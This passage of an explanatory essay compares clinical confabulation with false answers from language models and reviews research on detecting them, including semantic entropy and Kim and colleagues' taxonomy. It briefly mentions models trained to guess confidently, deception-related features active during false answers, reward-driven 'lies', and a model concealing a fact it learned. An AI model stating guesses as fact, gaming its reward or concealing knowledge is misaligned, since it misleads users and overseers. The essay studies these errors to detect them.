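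So Claude has something like a check, and the check can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Spontaneous confabulators similarly did badly on Schnider's picture test once every picture was familiar. But those patients had trouble placing a memory in time, whereas Claude seems to have treated knowledge of a person as knowledge of their papers. The finding also calls for caution, because the researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. It also does not directly explain "Hartwell and Osei", because a student who asks only for research on a topic gives the model no author's name to recognise.

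Another difference is that patients started with a working check and lost some of it through illness or injury, whereas a language model starts by continuing whatever text it receives and acquires the tendency to decline to answer only when its developers train it as an assistant. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting* (2023) raises a related objection to both "hallucination" and "confabulation", which is that doctors use these words for the results of a malfunction. A model that invents a citation may be working as its training shaped it to.

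An internal sign of ignorance would not prove that a model is aware of being wrong. Brain scans can show differences between true and false memories even when people are equally willing to accept both. If such a difference doesn't count as awareness in a person, a feature inside Claude shouldn't either. The Anthropic research does show that "the model has no idea" is too simple, because the network contains information about what it has learned, and this information sometimes prevents a false answer.

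### Guesses without shame

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, offers a different explanation. Students who don't know the answer to a multiple-choice question usually guess, because they have nothing to lose. Few would answer an essay question by inventing a historian called John Smith, even though this too has a tiny chance of being right, because they would be too embarrassed. Alexander argues that training rewards models for guessing and gives them no such embarrassment, so they guess on any kind of question. The old theory was that patients confabulate out of embarrassment, whereas Alexander attributes models' guesses to its absence.

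*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) also argues that training and testing reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). With a penalty of three points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

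Alexander's claim that training doesn't punish wrong guesses needs correcting. In the first stage of training, a model does not choose between guessing and staying silent. It only predicts the next piece of text, and the less probability it gave to the actual text, the larger the penalty. If one in a hundred people in similar sentences has the surname Smith, the best prediction gives Smith a probability of 1%, which is not reckless. Problems arise when the program picks a name and prints it as a plain statement, or when developers later reward the model for answers under a scoring rule that counts silence as failure.

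The guessing account fits some false answers well. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give the number if it knew. In ten separate trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt and the correct answer is 1. Their analysis also covers models that can reason at length or search for documents, so these abilities alone do not remove the incentive to guess.

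A guess differs from a confabulation in whether the speaker believes it. HW believed that he had been married for four months, whereas a student who writes "John Smith" knows that the name is probably wrong. Alexander thinks that models are closer to the student. He says researchers find that features related to deception are active while a model gives a false answer, and he considered calling such answers lies until friends dissuaded him. Those features might also be active for fiction or uncertainty, however, so the finding doesn't establish that the model is bluffing. The Karpathy case suggests the opposite, since features that normally accompany a known answer were active. The two findings may concern different kinds of error. A model might give some false answers after a misleading signal of familiarity and others despite signals that the answer is unknown, and only the first kind would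 closely resemble a patient's confabulation.

### "Fabrication" and the question of stigma

Some researchers would rather avoid psychiatric words altogether, partly because of stigma. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports an exchange of letters in which Thornton proposed "confabulation", with invented references as an example, and Brender agreed that using "hallucination" for AI is stigmatising and "should be abandoned". *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how different fields use these terms, points out that "confabulation" is also the name of a symptom in people with dementia or brain injuries. It favours "fact fabrication", which it says covers many of the same errors without the negative connotations. But "fabrication" often suggests deliberate invention, and in science it is the name of a kind of fraud, so the term may imply that the model meant to deceive, which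 "confabulation" rules out.

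## Confabulation as a measurable subset of model errors

Hinton, like Smith and colleagues, wants "confabulation" to replace "hallucination". Other researchers keep "hallucination" for false answers in general and use "confabulation" for one kind that they can measure. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary here means that the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices).

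Their example is sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. When someone asks what the drug targets, a model may answer G12C on one occasion and G12D, a different mutant, on another, although the instructions are identical. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that look similar but have other causes:

- consistent errors that a model learned from bad data, such as common misconceptions
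- "lies" in pursuit of a reward, where training has made a false answer pay
- systematic failures of reasoning, or of applying what the model learned to new cases

They think it unhelpful to put all of these under one name, because the mechanisms differ.

### Semantic entropy

One way to find arbitrary answers is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers change. But the wording can change while the meaning stays the same, as with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A measure based only on the text, which Farquhar and colleagues call naive entropy, counts these as three different answers and makes the model seem unsure.

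Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. It takes four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question, changing only the seed.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Farquhar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5, make this judgement.
3. Find the probability *p*(*c*) of each group *c*. The full method adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the ten answers, and works about as well.
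4. Calculate SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*), where Σ means adding up over all the groups and ln is the natural logarithm.

With invented counts for the sotorasib question, the simpler version gives these results:

| Ten answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten the same | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| Six G12C, four G12D | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) | 0.67 |
| Ten different answers | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

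The formula does not use the correct answer. Four answers of G12C and six of G12D would also give 0.67, and ten answers of G12D would give 0. A high score therefore indicates that the model is unreliable on this question but does not identify which of its answers is wrong.

The score can also be high because a question has many correct answers. If a student asked ten times for an article on night work and memory and got ten different real articles, the score would be 2.30, the same as for ten invented ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish between uncertainty from limited information and uncertainty in the data itself.

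For longer texts they used a less direct method that would suit citations better. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and split the biographies into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model then wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions. For the citation "Hartwell and Osei (2014)", one question might be who wrote the 2014 article on delayed recall in hospital nurses. If the surnames changed every time, the citation would probably be invented.

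Grouping the answers can also go wrong. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The program put these in separate groups, so a model that was right every time looked uncertain. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) use "confabulation" in much the same sense as Farquhar and colleagues but criticise this all-or-nothing grouping. They point out that the result can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. Their method instead lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

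### How well it predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of six models and five sets of questions. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, simple arithmetic problems and questions taken from Google searches. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the researchers withheld the passage, because otherwise the models made too few mistakes to study.

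They scored the method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer from a model as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and naive entropy 0.691.

Another method showed a model its own answers and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True" as a verdict on the main one. This scored only 0.698, even with some worked examples. The variation in a model's answers therefore held information about its errors that its verdicts mostly missed. However, the verdicts seemed to improve in larger models, and the models tested (versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral) are now very old. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML,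 the Oxford group that did the research, noted in 2024 that newer models were available. The scores are evidence that measuring variation in answers can work, but they are a poor guide to how often current models confabulate.

A more basic limitation is that the AUROC measures how well the method detects wrong answers of every kind. The researchers did not sort the errors by cause, so they could not check whether the ones they caught were confabulations. They argue that 0.790 is a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because consistent errors, which semantic entropy can't detect, lower the score. They also compared the method with a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers, which could in principle learn to detect any kind of error. The classifier scored 0.687, and they conclude that confabulations must be a large share of the errors. This is plausible,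 but the argument is not strong, since the classifier may have been a poor one.

If a model answers G12D all ten times, the method does not flag the error. Farquhar made the same point in the University of Oxford press release *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, and added that the most dangerous failures are "confident and systematic". A user who treats a low score as proof that an answer is true could be worse off than one who has no score.

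### Errors that no rewording corrects

Two years later, Yarin Gal, senior author of the 2024 study, co-wrote a paper that gives the word almost the opposite meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 91 research papers with "hallucination" in the title, finds that only 35% limited the term to confident errors, and proposes that everyone do so. It counts an answer as confident if it expresses no uncertainty, so "I'm not sure, but maybe G12D" is an error but not a hallucination.

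Kim and colleagues then use a test to divide hallucinations into semantic illusions and confabulations. A researcher rewords the question, varies the instructions and changes the sampling settings, without adding hints. If the model answers correctly under any of these conditions, the original error was a semantic illusion. If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, it was a confabulation. The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on questions such as the one about Moses and the Ark, which people get wrong although they know the story. They chose "confabulation" because they understand the clinical word to mean errors caused by missing or inaccessible memories.

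They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small models far behind today's best, using short factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had to answer from their weights alone. The researchers combined up to 30 rewordings of each question with five sampling settings and three instructions to give only an answer. About ten rewordings were enough for the labels to be fairly stable. Of the questions the models first got wrong, 36% were labelled confabulations, 62% semantic illusions and 2% expressed uncertainty.

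These shares depend on which rewordings the researchers tried. An error classed as a confabulation can be reclassified as a semantic illusion if another rewording produces a correct answer. The reverse can't happen, because further wrong answers don't cancel a correct one. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible.

It's less clear that every semantic illusion involves real knowledge. For a typical one, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing right would get at least one correct answer in 30 independent attempts about 96% of the time. Answers to similar questions are not independent, so the actual chance would be lower. Kim and colleagues ruled out hints by checking that the rewordings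 did not make the correct answer more probable, but this check does not rule out lucky guesses.

The researchers also added a fourth instruction telling the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Apparently the models had stated many errors confidently because nobody had offered them an alternative. But the labelling rule exaggerates the change. If a model never answers a question correctly, a single "I don't know" under any condition removes the question from the confabulation group, even if all its other answers are false. The drop therefore doesn't show that adding this instruction to a question would prevent nine in ten confabulations.

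Kim and colleagues then tested existing techniques on each kind of error. Without the "I don't know" instruction, techniques that rely on signs of uncertainty missed about a third of both confabulations and semantic illusions. On average, they corrected only 3.9% of the confabulations they detected, compared with 29.5% of the semantic illusions. This result follows partly from the definitions, since an error that persists through dozens of rewordings will probably persist through other treatments that add no information. Kim and colleagues reply that the techniques were given only the original question and that many of them don't use rewording.

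Techniques that supply outside knowledge are a fairer test, because a model that lacks a fact should benefit from being given it. They corrected about 20% of confabulations, more than any other kind of technique, but they corrected a larger share of semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often doesn't contain the missing fact. They advise rewording a question first, since this takes little effort, and looking for outside information if the error persists.

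### Comparing the two definitions

The two definitions agree on only one of the four main patterns. The table assumes that the model's original answer was wrong.

| Answers when someone asks again | Farquhar and colleagues (2024) | Kim and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always wrong, but varying | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always the same wrong answer | Consistent error, not a confabulation | Confabulation |
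| Never right, uncertainty sometimes expressed | Not specified | Expressed uncertainty, not a hallucination |

Farquhar and colleagues use the sotorasib question to explain what a confabulation is, but neither of the model's answers to it counts as a confabulation under Kim and colleagues' definition. If the original answer was G12C, it was correct. If it was G12D, the error is a semantic illusion, because the model also produces G12C.

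Farquhar and colleagues also mean something different from Kim and colleagues by asking again. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the same question with new seeds, although they suggest that rewording it could be a useful extension. If a model gave the same wrong answer to every repetition but the right answer to a rewording, semantic entropy would be 0 and would not detect the error, whereas Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion.

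Clinical definitions don't mention whether a false answer changes. Patients repeat some confabulations and vary others, so requiring the answer either to vary or to persist would exclude cases that a doctor would include. If HW said every day that he had been married for four months, his answer would be too consistent to count as a confabulation under Farquhar and colleagues' definition. If he gave the right figure when someone rephrased the question, Kim and colleagues would call his first answer an illusion.

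OATML describes a confabulating model as making something up for "no reason", which also fits patients poorly, since their false answers are often old habits. Kim and colleagues emphasize missing memories, but many people with severe amnesia never confabulate. Kim and colleagues also require confidence, which is an important feature of confabulation in patients, who usually state their false memories without any sign of doubt. Farquhar and colleagues require only that the answer be fluent.

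The 2024 definition is closer to the clinical one in how it treats the source of a false answer. It excludes deliberate lies and mistakes that the model learned from its training data. Under the 2026 definition, a model that repeats a popular myth in every test is confabulating, whereas de Boer and colleagues would call it misinformed. A model that consistently concealed a fact it had learned would also count as confabulating, because the test is based only on its answers. The 2024 definition therefore seems slightly closer to the clinical one overall, even though semantic entropy would miss every patient who sticks to the same story.

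### Broader uses of the word

Other writers use "confabulation" much more loosely. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to the risks of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies it to any false content that a system presents confidently. The guide also includes output that departs from the user's input or contradicts the system's earlier output. This covers most of what engineers call hallucination, so NIST has changed the word without narrowing the category. In a footnote, NIST reports the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to machines, but it doesn't mention that "confabulation" might do the same. Use of the guide is voluntary. NIST's page *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed it in June 2026, although the agency was revising the general framework that the guide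 accompanies.

Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025), in *ReFACT*, use "scientific confabulation" for scientific text that is fluent and plausible but false. To test whether models can detect it, they took good answers from a science forum on Reddit and had a language model introduce errors, for example by changing "DNA" to "RNA". Human reviewers kept 1,001 convincing examples. These false statements are deliberate, and recent clinical definitions of confabulation exclude deliberate falsehoods.

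Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, uses software to represent each answer as a point in space, with similar texts close together. Marín classes an answer as a confabulation if its point falls outside the region of plausible answers to the question. Under this definition, giving Sydney as the capital of Australia is an ordinary factual error, because its point is close to that of the correct answer, Canberra. This differs from the definition used by Wang and colleagues, who require a confabulation to be plausible.

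Marín's test data are nevertheless closer to the clinical meaning of confabulation than Wang and colleagues'. One person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, a procedure Marín modelled on provoked confabulation. Asked about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, the person invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals. The answer used the same financial vocabulary as a correct one, so its point lay close to the correct answer's. By Marín's own definition, it would be a factual error rather than a confabulation.
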